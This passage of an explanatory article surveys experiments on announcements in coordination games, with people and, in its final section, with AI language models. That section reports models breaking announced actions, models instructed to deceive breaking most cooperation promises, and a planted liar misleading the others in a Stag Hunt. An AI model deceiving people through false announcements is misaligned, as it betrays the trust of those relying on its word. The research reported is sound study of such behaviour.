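| 6 | 2 | 19 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 41 | 1 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 3 |

The most profitable reply to an output of 6 or 8 is 8, and nearly all followers chose it. The most profitable reply to 12 is 6, but 17 of 27 followers chose a larger output. Choosing 8 reduced the follower's profit from 36 to 32 and the leader's from 72 to 48. Choosing 12 reduced both profits to zero. By these counts, when the other firm waited, leaders who committed to 12 earned an average of 51.6, and those who committed to 8 earned 64.4.

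Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts these replies well, although Huck and colleagues don't make the comparison. Facing an output of 12, a follower whose a is above 0.2 should prefer 8 to 6, and one whose a is above 2 should choose 12. With the values fitted to the ultimatum game, the formula predicts that 30 percent of followers will choose 6, 60 percent 8 and 10 percent 12. The actual figures were 37, 52 and 11 percent. The fit is encouraging, but it is based on only 27 decisions, some of them by the same people.

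A listener is more likely to refuse in the leader-follower game than in the Battle of the Sexes because the refusal can be partial. A follower can give up 4 of its own payoff to reduce the leader's by 24, while a listener choosing between two places in the Battle of the Sexes can object only by missing the meeting.

In the version with more choices, firms that committed to 8 earned an average of 59.4, while those that committed to 12 earned 32.5. These averages include rounds in which both firms committed at once, so punishment explains only part of the difference. One firm committed to a large output and the other gave its best reply in only 24 of 445 markets.

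Followers in this version punished large outputs more as they gained experience. A follower who wants only profit should make half a unit less for each extra unit the leader makes. In the first 15 rounds, followers cut their output by only about 0.15 units for each extra unit, and in the last 15 they raised it by about 0.44. Based on the line that Huck and colleagues fitted to these later replies, a leader would earn most by committing to about 7 units. Leaders moved in this direction, as outputs of 6 and 7 rose from 9.9 percent of commitments in the first half of the experiment to 24.4 percent in the second.

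Followers were less severe when the experimenters decided who would lead. *Stackelberg beats cournot* reports that, in markets with assigned roles, total output was higher when one firm led than when both chose at once. In the randomly paired markets, leaders produced about 10.2 units on average and followers about 8.3, so leaders kept some of their advantage. Followers may have been less severe because people resent a rival who takes the lead more than one who was given it.

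Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) offer an explanation that doesn't involve fairness. They use a model similar to level-k in which players sometimes make mistakes. It accounts for the main features of the experiment, including why few leaders commit to 12. Limited foresight is a less convincing explanation of the followers' behaviour, because a follower who can see the leader's output doesn't need to predict it.

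Random mistakes don't explain it well either. A follower loses the same profit, 4, by replying to 8 units with 6 as by replying to 12 with 8. Yet only 3 of 45 followers did the first, while 14 of 27 did the second. Some of these 14 may have been used to making 8 units, but habit wouldn't explain why followers in the longer experiment made more when the leader made more.

### If the listener has something to fall back on

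A listener who doesn't care about fairness may still refuse if it expects to do better without the announcement. *Announcements as an equilibrium selection device*, by Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and colleagues including Paolo Piacquadio, studies this problem in games with several equilibria where one player can announce what it will do. Both players know what outcome to expect if they fail to coordinate, which is called the outside option. The paper finds that, to be credible, the speaker may have to announce something worse for itself than what it would choose if it could bind itself.

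A made-up example shows why. Suppose two friends usually toss a coin to choose between their favourite places. Each gets 3 at their own favourite and 1 at the other's, so the toss gives each of them 2 on average. They could also meet at a third place, which is worth 2.2 to each. The speaker would most like to announce their own favourite and get 3, but the listener would get only 1 there and can answer "let's toss for it, as usual". If the speaker expects this answer to prevail, they have no reason to go through with their plan, and the listener has no reason to believe the announcement. Announcing the third place gives both friends more than the toss, so the listener accepts and the speaker gets 2.2.

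The more the listener expects to get without an agreement, the more the speaker has to offer. A speaker who was already at their favourite place and couldn't leave would get 3, because the toss would no longer be possible. If the friends had no custom and would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium, the listener would expect only 3/4 and accept 1.

Here the listener compares its payoff with what it could get otherwise, whereas in Fehr and Schmidt's explanation it compares its payoff with the speaker's. Both comparisons can matter at once. In the example, a listener whose a is above 1/2 would refuse the speaker's favourite even if it would get nothing otherwise.

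### Refusing just often enough

A listener could also refuse as a matter of policy, to influence what speakers announce. In an ultimatum game over 10 dollars, the listener could reject every offer below 5 dollars, the amount it considers fair. But two people whose ideas of fairness differed by a cent would then get nothing. If the listener instead accepted every offer, anyone who knew this would offer it as little as possible.

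Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* gives a formula for Yudkowsky's compromise, in which the responder refuses unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. If 5 is fair, the probability of accepting an offer of q dollars, when q is less than 5, is

p = (5/(10 − q))^1.01.

Without the exponent, the proposer would expect exactly 5 from any offer up to that amount. The exponent makes each lower offer slightly worse for the proposer:

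| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's expected payoff | Responder's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 83.2% | 4.99 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 71.2% | 4.98 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 55.2% | 4.97 | 0.55 |

The proposer loses very little by asking for too much, while the responder loses a great deal. The responder accepts this imbalance because the purpose is to remove the proposer's reason for making a low offer, not to equalize their payoffs.

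The same calculation works when the speaker still gets something after a refusal. Let F be the speaker's payoff from the fair outcome, D its payoff if the listener accepts its demand, and R its payoff if the listener refuses. The listener should accept with a probability just below (F − R)/(D − R). In the Battle of the Sexes, if the fair outcome is a coin toss worth 2 to each player, a listener who hears "I'm going to my favourite" should accept slightly less than two thirds of the time.

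Arbital also applies the idea to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. One player announces that it will cooperate in two rounds out of three as long as the other always cooperates, and will otherwise defect permanently. If the listener accepts, the speaker gets 7 every three rounds and the listener gets 4. If the listener refuses, each gets 3.

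A listener who considers only its own payoff would accept the announced action. A listener who thinks the speaker's fair share is 6 should accept with a probability below (6 − 3)/(7 − 3), or 3/4, so that the speaker averages less than 6. Arbital suggests 74 percent, which gives the speaker an average of 5.96 and the listener 3.74.

People in Fehr and Schmidt's model are more lenient than this policy. They refuse often enough to make very low offers unprofitable, but not moderately low ones. They accept 90 percent of offers of a third of the money, whereas the policy would accept fewer than 75 percent. A selfish proposer who offers them a third therefore keeps 60 percent of the money on average, more than the half it would get from an equal split.

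### If the two disagree about what is fair

Both sides may want a fair outcome and honestly disagree about what it is. An earlier proposal, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013), considers two agents who play a Prisoner's Dilemma for four rounds. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. If one defects once while the other always cooperates, the defector gets 14 and the cooperator gets 9. The cooperator should refuse this arrangement, even though 9 is more than the 8 it would get if both always defected, because otherwise anyone who could predict its choice would demand the same.

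Suppose the first agent thinks that 12 each is fair, and the second thinks that it should get 13 and the first 11. If the first agent gave in, it would reward others for having a self-serving idea of fairness. If both insisted, they would get 8 each. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept less than what one considers one's fair share only if the other agent also gets less than what one considers fair for it.

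Payoffs of 10 for the first agent and 11 for the second satisfy this rule from both points of view. The first agent thinks the second deserved 12, and the second thinks the first deserved 11. Neither has gained by disagreeing, and both get more than 8.

In a reply to the post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side exactly what the other considers fair for it, so that each side in effect caps the other's payoff. The agents would then get 11 and 12, which is better for both. In the 10-dollar case, if the proposer thinks its fair share is 6 and the responder thinks it is 5, the same rule gives the proposer 5 and the responder 4, and they give up the remaining dollar. Under random refusal, the responder would get only about 3.33, because each refusal also destroys its own share. The cap therefore wastes less, but it requires a way to reduce one side's payoff without reducing the other's.

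A commenter pointed out a weakness in Armstrong's version. Each side's payoff depends only on the other's idea of fairness, so neither loses anything by claiming too much. The proposer gets $5 whether it claims $5 or $6, but claiming $6 costs the responder a dollar. A slightly spiteful proposer would therefore claim $6, and an indifferent one might.

A small extra penalty solves this problem. If each agent reduced the other's capped payoff by 1 in the repeated game, they would get 10 and 11, as in Yudkowsky's example. The penalty gives each agent a reason to moderate its claims, but it also hurts those who disagree honestly. The commenter thought that agents who could read each other's decision procedures might reduce the penalty almost to zero, while agents who trusted each other less would need a larger one.

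Two programs negotiating for their owners could first look for a plan that is fair by both their standards, and use the cap only if they find none. Each would then limit the other's expected payoff to what is fair by its own standard, minus a small penalty. *Cooperative Oracles* develops a formal version of Yudkowsky's idea for games in which each player has its own "fair set", the outcomes that don't exploit it by its own standard.

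None of these proposals determines what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes that each agent already has a view of what is fair and asks how the agent should act on it. There is also no standard way to compare different agents' payoffs. The rules limit the damage from disagreement, but larger disagreements still do more damage. If the proposer thought it deserved 9 of the 10 dollars and the responder thought it deserved 5, the cap would give the proposer 5 dollars and the responder 1, and waste the other 4.

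### Does refusing harm the refuser?

Under standard economic theory, a rational responder should accept 4 dollars, because the offer has already been made and rejecting it leaves the responder with nothing. Supporters of logical decision theory reply that an agent should choose the best policy, taking into account that others may predict it. If proposers know that the responder often rejects low offers, they will offer 5 dollars, and the responder will rarely have to reject anything.

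This reply depends on how many proposers know the policy and adapt to it. Suppose a fraction k do so and offer 5, while the rest offer 1 to everyone. By the formula above, the responder expects 5k + 0.55(1 − k), compared with 1 if it accepts everything and all proposers offer 1. The policy is better if k is above about 0.1. If the low offers are 4 instead of 1, k must be above about 0.4. Refusal is therefore a better policy against very unfair offers than against slightly unfair ones.

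The duopoly experiment supports both the objection and the reply. In two of the three longer sessions, followers at first made about 8 units whatever the leader did, and later responded to large outputs with large outputs of their own. Leaders in those sessions chose 6 or 7 units more often in the second half. In the third session, followers began close to the most profitable replies, and leaders became more likely to choose 10 units. Three sessions are a small sample, but the differences are consistent with leaders responding to the followers they meet.

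Punishing greedy leaders was also expensive. Firms that waited earned an average of 53.5, compared with 59.4 for firms that committed to 8, and Huck and colleagues attribute these low earnings to the cost of punishment. Because the pairs changed every round, a follower who taught a leader to be moderate often helped someone else. A listener who expects to meet the same speaker again has more to gain from refusing.

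Refusal also has less effect if the speaker can turn to someone else. Yudkowsky notes that a buyer who is offered half the usual quantity at an unfairly low price loses nothing if a shop next door will sell the other half on the same terms. So the listener has to account for the speaker's other opportunities when deciding how often to refuse.

A responder can also use a known policy of refusal to demand too much. If the proposer makes whatever offer earns it the most, it will offer 9 dollars to a responder known to reject anything less. The responder has the same kind of advantage as a speaker who commits first, and two agents who both seek that advantage may end up in a commitment race. Yudkowsky's policy avoids this by accepting any offer that is at least fair.

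## What happens when people announce their choices in experiments?

When people can announce their choices in laboratory games, they usually coordinate more often than when they can't communicate. But some speakers break their word, and those who keep it don't always earn more. So it helps to ask separately whether speakers did what they announced, whether the players coordinated, and how much each earned.

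In most of the experiments, people play a small game for money over 8 to 22 rounds, usually with a new anonymous partner each time, and each message names one of the available actions. Ellingsen and Östling warn that averages over many rounds are weak evidence of how people behave in a game they have never seen. They add that players may care about more than the money.

### One speaker or two in the Battle of the Sexes

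Ellingsen and Östling report that in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, pairs coordinated 48 percent of the time without messages, 95 percent when one player could send a message, and 55 percent when both could send one at the same time. When both could send messages, 27 percent of players chose not to, compared with 5 percent when only one could. Pairs coordinated more often with three rounds of two-way messages than with one.

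Cabrales and colleagues recall that the speakers chose the outcome they preferred and the listeners went along. With payoffs of 3 and 1, a speaker who always did this and coordinated with the listener 95 percent of the time would average 2.85, and the listener 0.95. Players who coordinated 48 percent of the time without communicating would average 0.96 each. Communication would therefore roughly triple the speaker's payoff but leave the listener no better off. The listener gains only in comparison with the mixed equilibrium, where the average payoff is lower.

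Only about 5 percent of pairs failed to coordinate, so few listeners can have refused to follow. With payoffs of 3 and 1, the weights on inequality that Fehr and Schmidt fitted to bargaining experiments imply that at least 40 percent would refuse. Listeners may have been more tolerant of unequal payoffs because neither meeting place offered an equal split.

### Conflicting results from the Stag Hunt

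Experimenters have reached different conclusions about whether a second speaker helps in the Stag Hunt. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, used a version in which hunting hare paid 800 whatever the other player did. Two stag hunters got 1,000 each and a lone stag hunter got nothing, so stag was the better choice only for someone at least 80 percent sure of the other. Burton, Loomes and Sefton (2005), in *Communication and Efficiency in Coordination Game Experiments*, used somewhat different payoffs. Clark and colleagues tested two-way messages with the 1992 payoffs and with a second set. These are the percentages of pairs in which both players hunted stag, as Ellingsen and Östling report them:

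| Experiment | Silence | One speaker | Two speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 0 | 53 | 91 |
| Burton and colleagues | – | 52 | 34 |
| Clark and colleagues, 1992 payoffs | 2 | – | 70 |
| Clark and colleagues, second set | – | – | 19 |

The figures for the 1992 experiment cover only the last 11 of its 22 rounds. Charness, who obtained the full data, reports that in the first 11 rounds both players hunted stag 65 percent of the time when one player could announce a choice and 10 percent of the time when neither could. Coordination on stag declined in the later rounds in both cases, but letting one player speak made about the same difference throughout.

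In the second set of payoffs used by Clark and colleagues, a hare hunter earned 900 if the other player hunted stag and 700 if not, so a hare hunter had a reason to say "stag". This is the situation Aumann described. Players announced stag 81 percent of the time but hunted it only 42 percent of the time. Even when both had announced stag, they hunted it only half the time, compared with 96 percent under the 1992 payoffs. Without messages, players hunted stag only 19 percent of the time, so the messages had some effect.

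This is weaker evidence for Aumann than it seems, because the second set also made stag riskier. A player now had to be 87.5 percent sure that the other would hunt stag, instead of 80 percent. Removing the reason to lie didn't get most players to hunt stag either. In a third game, where players had a clear incentive to be truthful, only about half of the messages were "stag", and players hunted stag about 30 percent of the time. Many seem to have used their messages to agree on the safe outcome.

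In the experiment by Burton and colleagues, most players announced stag and hunted it if their partner had also announced it. A significant minority misstated their intentions, and some of the sessions with such players ended with people announcing stag but hunting hare. Results also varied widely between sessions in the 1992 experiment. The first few rounds can apparently determine how the rest go, so an average of 34 or 91 percent depends partly on how a few groups happened to start.

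### A direct test of Aumann's objection

Charness tested the objection with students in Barcelona, using one speaker and three versions of the Stag Hunt. Two stag hunters got 90 pesetas each, and two hare hunters got 70 each. A hare hunter got 80 if the other hunted stag, so every speaker wanted the listener to hunt stag. A lone stag hunter got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. The last version has the same payoffs as the Stag Hunt table used earlier, multiplied by ten. To prefer stag, a player had to be 2/3, 6/7 or 7/8 sure of the other. (The paper gives the middle figure as 5/6, but its payoffs imply 6/7.)

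In each of 10 rounds, one player was randomly chosen to speak. The speaker marked A or B on a slip of paper that began "I intend to play", the experimenters delivered it, and then both players chose. The instructions, reprinted in an earlier version of the paper, *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998), told speakers they could choose either action, whichever they had marked.

Speakers announced stag in 315 of 330 cases. They kept their word 94 percent of the time, and listeners hunted stag equally often after hearing the announcement. The table compares these results with those of other students who played in silence. The speakers' and listeners' average payoffs aren't in the paper but can be calculated from its counts of outcomes.

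| Payoff of a lone stag hunter | Both hunt stag, silence | Both hunt stag, one speaker | Average payoff, silence | Speaker's average | Listener's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% | 84% | 72.2 | 86.0 | 86.5 |
| 10 | 13% | 88% | 59.2 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
| 0 | 17% | 86% | 66.8 | 86.4 | 81.1 |

Both sides gained in every version, and by similar amounts. In the two riskier versions, players without announcements earned less than the 70 they would have earned by all hunting hare, because many tried for the stag alone.

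Speakers who kept their word also earned more. In the riskiest version, listeners hunted stag after 85 of 89 stag announcements, more than the 7/8 needed to make stag the speaker's better choice. Speakers who kept their word averaged 87.7, while the ten who switched to hare averaged 78. Aumann's conclusion that the announcement would convey no information was wrong for these students.

To test whether the students had kept their word only because they had put it in writing, Charness had others play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same slips of paper. Speakers promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases but did so in only 7 of those, so a written message was not enough to make people act against their own interests.

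Charness also ran new sessions with one speaker, using the payoffs from two of the conflicting studies. With the 1992 payoffs, a hare hunter had nothing to gain from lying, and 20 of the 23 speakers who hunted hare had said they would. With the second set used by Clark and colleagues, a hare hunter could gain from lying, as Aumann's argument suggests, and all 13 speakers who hunted hare had announced stag. Although speakers were more truthful with the 1992 payoffs, both players hunted stag in only 72 percent of pairs, compared with 84 percent with the other set, because more speakers truthfully announced hare.

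So the payoffs alone can't explain why only 19 percent of pairs succeeded in the earlier study. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that people may trust a slip of paper more than a message on a screen, or that students in the two places may have expected different things of each other. The experiments don't show which of these matters most.

### When the speaker has already chosen

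Farrell had accepted that Aumann's argument applies to speakers who choose their action before they talk. Charness tested this with the middle version of the game, in which a lone stag hunter gets 10. Speakers now filled in their decision sheet before marking a slip to indicate what they had chosen. Listeners knew the order.

Slightly fewer than half of the speakers had chosen stag, and all but one of them said so. Of the 95 who had chosen hare, 63 also claimed to have chosen stag, so only 57 percent of stag messages were true, far below the 6/7 at which a listener should start to believe them. Listeners nevertheless hunted stag after 56 percent of these messages. A listener who did so could expect about 56 pesetas, compared with 76 from hunting hare.

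| Middle version of the game | Both hunt stag | Players choose different actions | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 13% | 44% | 59 |
| Action first, then message | 38% | 18% | 73 |
| Message first, then action | 88% | 9% | 85 |

The six groups differed widely, which the averages don't show. In one group, all 60 choices that followed a stag message were stag, and in another only 3 of 46 were. Trusting the message was therefore sensible in the first group but would usually have lowered a listener's payoff in the second. With only six groups, the most cautious statistical test can distinguish these results from those when the message came first, but not from those when players sent no messages.

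Some of the gain over silence came from the 32 speakers who honestly said they were choosing hare. Their listeners always chose hare too, so these pairs at least avoided a mismatch.

In Schlag and Vida's later model, the order of choosing and announcing can matter because a speaker who hasn't chosen yet can still respond to being believed. Charness offers a psychological explanation, that choosing first draws attention to the speaker's motive for lying. Both explanations fit the average result, but neither accounts for the group in which everyone hunted stag.

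### Does keeping one's word pay?

In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000), students at the University of Pittsburgh played ten rounds each of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner every round. From the second round on, the computer picked one player in each pair to announce an action. Speakers did what they announced 89 percent of the time in the Stag Hunt, 63 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 54 percent in Chicken.

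In the Stag Hunt, the share of pairs choosing the same action rose from 51 percent without messages to 84 percent with them. The 84 percent includes pairs who both hunted hare, and the share of individual players who hunted stag without messages was 61 percent. Ellingsen and Östling mistakenly cite the study as showing that the share of pairs who both hunted stag rose from 61 to 84 percent. In Chicken, where coordination means that one player is tough and the other yields, coordination rose only from 48 to 53 percent.

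The speaker's gain is a separate matter, and the paper doesn't report it. It does report how often listeners cooperated after each message, which in the Stag Hunt means hunting stag and in Chicken means yielding. Together with the payoffs, this gives what a speaker could expect from keeping or breaking its word:

| Game and message | Listeners who cooperated | Speaker keeps its word | Speaker breaks its word | Average payoff in silence |
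|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, "stag" | 98% | 68.7 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Chicken, "yield" | 62% | 62.5 | 64.9 | 60.9 |
| Chicken, "tough" | 30% | 52.2 | 56.1 | 60.9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, "cooperate" | 50% | 40.2 | 60.2 | 43.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, "defect" | 16% | 46.4 | 19.7 | 43.4 |

Speakers clearly benefited from honestly announcing that they would play stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, half of the listeners cooperated with a speaker who promised to cooperate, far more than theory predicts. But speakers who kept this promise earned slightly less than the average player did without communication, while those who broke it earned much more. About half of the speakers who made the promise still kept it.

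The results for Chicken are more surprising. In theory, a player who announces toughness should get 80, because the listener gets 50 by yielding and only 40 by clashing. But 70 percent of listeners responded with toughness, so a speaker who carried out the announcement could expect to earn less than without communication. Fehr and Schmidt's weights imply exactly this rate of refusal, because yielding would leave the listener 30 behind the speaker. Listeners may have refused out of resentment, but they may also have disbelieved the speakers, who carried out only 43 percent of their announcements of toughness. At that rate, listeners earned slightly more by being tough than by yielding. Duffy and Feltovich ran only four such sessions, and the difference between listeners' replies to the two messages wasn't statistically significant.

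In other sessions, instead of a message, the listener saw what the partner had done in the previous round against someone else. Past actions predicted the partner's next move better than announcements did in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but less well in the Stag Hunt. In a later experiment, reported in *Words, Deeds and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich showed listeners both the message and the past action. Players did better when the two matched and worse when they conflicted.

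### When players don't know each other's payoffs

A speaker may also have to decide whether to reveal how much an outcome is worth to them. Cabrales and colleagues studied this in 2025 with 144 students at the University of York, who played 20 rounds of a Battle of the Sexes. Meeting at a player's own favourite place was worth £1 to that player, and meeting at the other's favourite was worth either 65 or 90 pence, an amount only that player knew. The messages stated this amount rather than an intended action, so they weren't strictly announcements, but they served a similar purpose because a speaker who said "90" was in effect offering to give way.

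About 80 percent of messages were true, whether one player spoke or both did, even though a selfish speaker should always say "65" because the listener will then be more willing to give way. Truthful speakers with the high value went to the listener's favourite 87 percent of the time, and those with the low value went to their own 88 percent of the time.

Pairs coordinated in 52 percent of rounds when neither player spoke, 63 percent when both did and 69 percent when only one did. Based on the paper's counts of outcomes, players averaged about 47 pence per round when neither spoke and 56 pence when both did. When only one spoke, the speaker averaged about 64 pence and the listener about 60. Two speakers who reported the same value had no obvious way to decide who should give way, a question that a single speaker's message always settled. The difference in payoffs between one and two speakers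 was only weakly significant over the whole experiment but clearer in the last ten rounds.

Speakers with the high value earned almost as much in this game when they told the truth (about 71 pence on average) as when they lied (74 pence). A larger gain from lying might have produced more lies. Cabrales and colleagues also suggest that people accepted the worse outcome because, over 20 rounds, nobody was always on the losing side.

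A speaker who knows more than the listener doesn't always gain from talking. In *Coordination in games with incomplete information* (McDaniel, 2011), two players decided whether to enter a market. Only the speaker knew whether the payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, and the speaker could announce whether they would enter. In the Stag Hunt, both players did best if both stayed out, which paid 4 each, but a player who stayed out alone got nothing. Informed speakers benefited from talking when a lone entrant in the Stag Hunt got 1, but not when a lone entrant got 3, which made staying out riskier. Each pair played all 16 rounds together, so some players may have kept their word to protect their reputation with their partner.

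### Larger groups

Coordination becomes harder when one person can spoil the outcome for everyone. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication* (Blume and Ortmann, 2007), players in groups of nine each chose a number from 1 to 7 in each of eight rounds. In one game, payoffs depended on a player's own number and the lowest number in the group. Each player got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 got only $0.10.

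If each of the other eight people will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile only when there is at least an even chance that all eight will choose 7. If they decide independently, each must choose 7 with a probability of about 92 percent. One person's promise can't provide that much assurance, because it gives no information about what the other seven will do.

Blume and Ortmann therefore let all nine players send a number before choosing, and showed everyone how many had sent each one. The messages helped groups reach the best outcome in this game and in one where payoffs depended on the median choice, which a single stray player can't change. Players' choices often matched their messages, even though players rarely all sent the same message at first. Ellingsen and Östling quote a survey of such experiments, which concludes that large groups can succeed, but only if everyone sends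 a message and can see all the others.

More time to talk can help when group members disagree about which outcome is best. In *Communication, coordination and networks*, longer conversations made coordination more efficient and more equal, mainly because messages converged before the players had to act.

Another approach is to make messages gradually harder to abandon. Avoyan and Ramos tested this in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, using a game where payoffs again depended on the lowest choice in the group. Players whose messages became binding step by step earned more than players whose messages never became binding.

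## Do AI language models keep to announced actions?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play these games by reading the rules as text and replying with a message and then an action. Like people in the laboratory, they nearly always take the action they announced in some games and rarely do in others. The main experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The newest models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By December 2026, the two companies' leading public models were GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

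### One word in the Stag Hunt

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four models play a Stag Hunt, either in silence or after each model had sent the others a single word. Messages raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 percent in groups of four different models (Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3). In groups of two same-family pairs, they raised cooperation from 52.2 to 100 percent and the average payoff from 17.9 to 30. GPT-4o and o1-preview also never coordinated in silence and always did with messages.

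In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), each player gets 10 if all four hunt stag. A stag hunter gets nothing if anyone hunts hare, while a hare hunter always gets 3. Stag is therefore the better choice for a player who thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that all the others will hunt it. Because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, they gain nothing by misleading them, and Aumann's objection doesn't apply. The low threshold and the lack of any gain from misleading others both make it easier for announcements to work.

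El Mir and colleagues then made one player in each group say "stag" and hunt hare in every round. The other players hunted stag 98 percent of the time in the first round, but only 43 percent in the second. Over five rounds, they earned an average of 1.5 per round, compared with 8.0 in groups without a planted liar. The liar earned 3 per round, also much less than an honest player in an honest group. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good after the first betrayal and averaged 2.42. Qwen and Llama mostly kept hunting stag and averaged 0.45.

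The models' choices also depended on what the instructions said about who could see the messages. In one version, each player saw only its two neighbours' messages. All four players hunted stag in 5 percent of rounds when the instructions mentioned this limit, and in every round when they didn't. El Mir and colleagues suspect that mentioning the limit made the models treat the player they couldn't hear from as a risk. But the second set of instructions also left out the number of players, so the models may have had no indication that there was a fourth. Even when everyone saw every message, switching to the second set raised coordination from 70 to 100 percent.

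Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, made a much larger comparison, with 19,200 pairs playing ten rounds each. They used small models, namely Gemma 2 9B, Granite 3.3 8B, and the 7B versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5. In their Stag Hunt, a hare hunter gets 3 if the other player hunts stag and 1 if not, so a player who plans to hunt hare does have a reason to say "stag". Across this and three other games, letting both players send a one-sentence message raised the average payoff by 0.404 to 1.036 per player per round, on a scale from 0 to 5.

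Part of this gain reflects how badly the models played without messages. Qwen and Granite changed their action after almost every round, even in games where one action was always better, and messages largely stopped this. The content of the message didn't always matter. In a follow-up test, Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's message with irrelevant text. Falcon's switching fell by 4.8 percentage points with the irrelevant text and 4.4 with the real message. Qwen's fell by 7.4 points with the irrelevant text and 12.9 with the real message, so over half of the real message's effect could have come from any extra text.

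### No clear gain in the Battle of the Sexes

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in a Battle of the Sexes game where meeting was worth 10 to one player and 7 to the other. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's coordination improved markedly without messages but only slightly with them. Llama did at least as well with messages as without them in Vietnamese, but often slightly worse with them in English and Arabic.

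This is weak evidence that messages do harm. Buscemi and colleagues ran each configuration only ten times, and the results varied widely. They also told each model to be either cooperative or selfish. More importantly, both players sent messages, which helped people far less than having only one player send them. So the experiment doesn't show what would happen if only one model announced its choice.

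A later study casts some doubt on the Stag Hunt results too. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3 in four games, including the Stag Hunt. Messages often changed how the models played, but the size and direction of the effect depended on the model. These models had been told to be cooperative or selfish, which may partly explain why they didn't show the near-perfect coordination that Madmoun and Lahlou found.

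### Promises to cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, keeping a promise to cooperate lowers the speaker's payoff in that round, but it can raise the speaker's total payoff if the same partners meet again. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had copies of Gemma 3 12B play 30 rounds with the same partner. The computer reversed each choice with 10 percent probability, so a player couldn't be sure whether its partner had broken a promise or had its choice reversed.

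Whether players kept their promises depended largely on their instructions. Players told not to deceive broke none of their promises to cooperate. Those told only to maximize their own payoff broke 1.1 percent, and those told to deceive broke 84 percent. Pairs of honest players earned more with messages than without, apparently because they returned to cooperation more readily after defections. After both players had defected, the chance that a payoff-maximizing player would cooperate again was 9 percent without messages and 22 percent with them. Against a payoff-maximizing player, a deceiver averaged 1.69 per round, while another payoff maximizer averaged 2.33.

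Honesty was less safe in a four-player game about a shared resource, where players who maintained it couldn't exclude those who didn't. When one deceiver played with three honest players, the deceiver's average score rose from 3.76 without messages to 7.13 with them, while the honest players' average fell from 2.14 to 1.38.

Madmoun and Lahlou found a similar problem in a game where four players contributed to a common fund and could pay to punish each other:

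| Fund multiplies contributions by | Contributions, silence | Contributions, messages | Payoff, silence | Payoff, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 48% | 71% | 184.4 | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | 55% | 100% | 457.9 | 480.0 |

With the lower multiplier, players who signalled that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment, so payoffs fell even though contributions rose. With the higher multiplier, the models kept their promises to contribute. Assuming that the four players share the fund equally, each gets back everything it puts in, so keeping the promise requires no sacrifice.

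### Announcements that the models didn't choose

A widely applicable figure for how often language models break promises is hard to obtain. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games, with groups of three to five players. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Qwen3. The models' actions differed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios. Averages for individual models ranged from 29.4 percent for the smaller Qwen3 to 68.2 percent for Gemini.

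Shi and colleagues sorted these deviations by their effects, assuming that everyone else did what they had announced. The last column shows how often the models made each kind of deviation when it was available:

| Deviation | Model's own payoff | Group's welfare | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Doesn't fall | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't rise | Rises | 27.7% |
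| Sabotaging | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise | 19.3% |

However, Shi and colleagues assigned these announcements rather than letting the models make them. They showed each model what everyone had supposedly announced, then asked it to act. Many deviations were best replies to this information.

In the Weakest Link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. Suppose a model's assigned announcement is 5 and the lowest of the others is 2. Keeping to the announcement would earn the model −4, while lowering its effort to 2 would earn it 2 and leave the others no worse off. The best reply is always to match the lowest effort that the others have announced. The assigned announcement does this in only one scenario in six, so a player that always gives its best reply will deviate 83 percent of the time (this calculation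 isn't in the paper). GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini deviated at exactly this rate, and all their deviations were win-win. The smaller Qwen3 kept to its announcements in at least 94 percent of these scenarios, usually to its own disadvantage.

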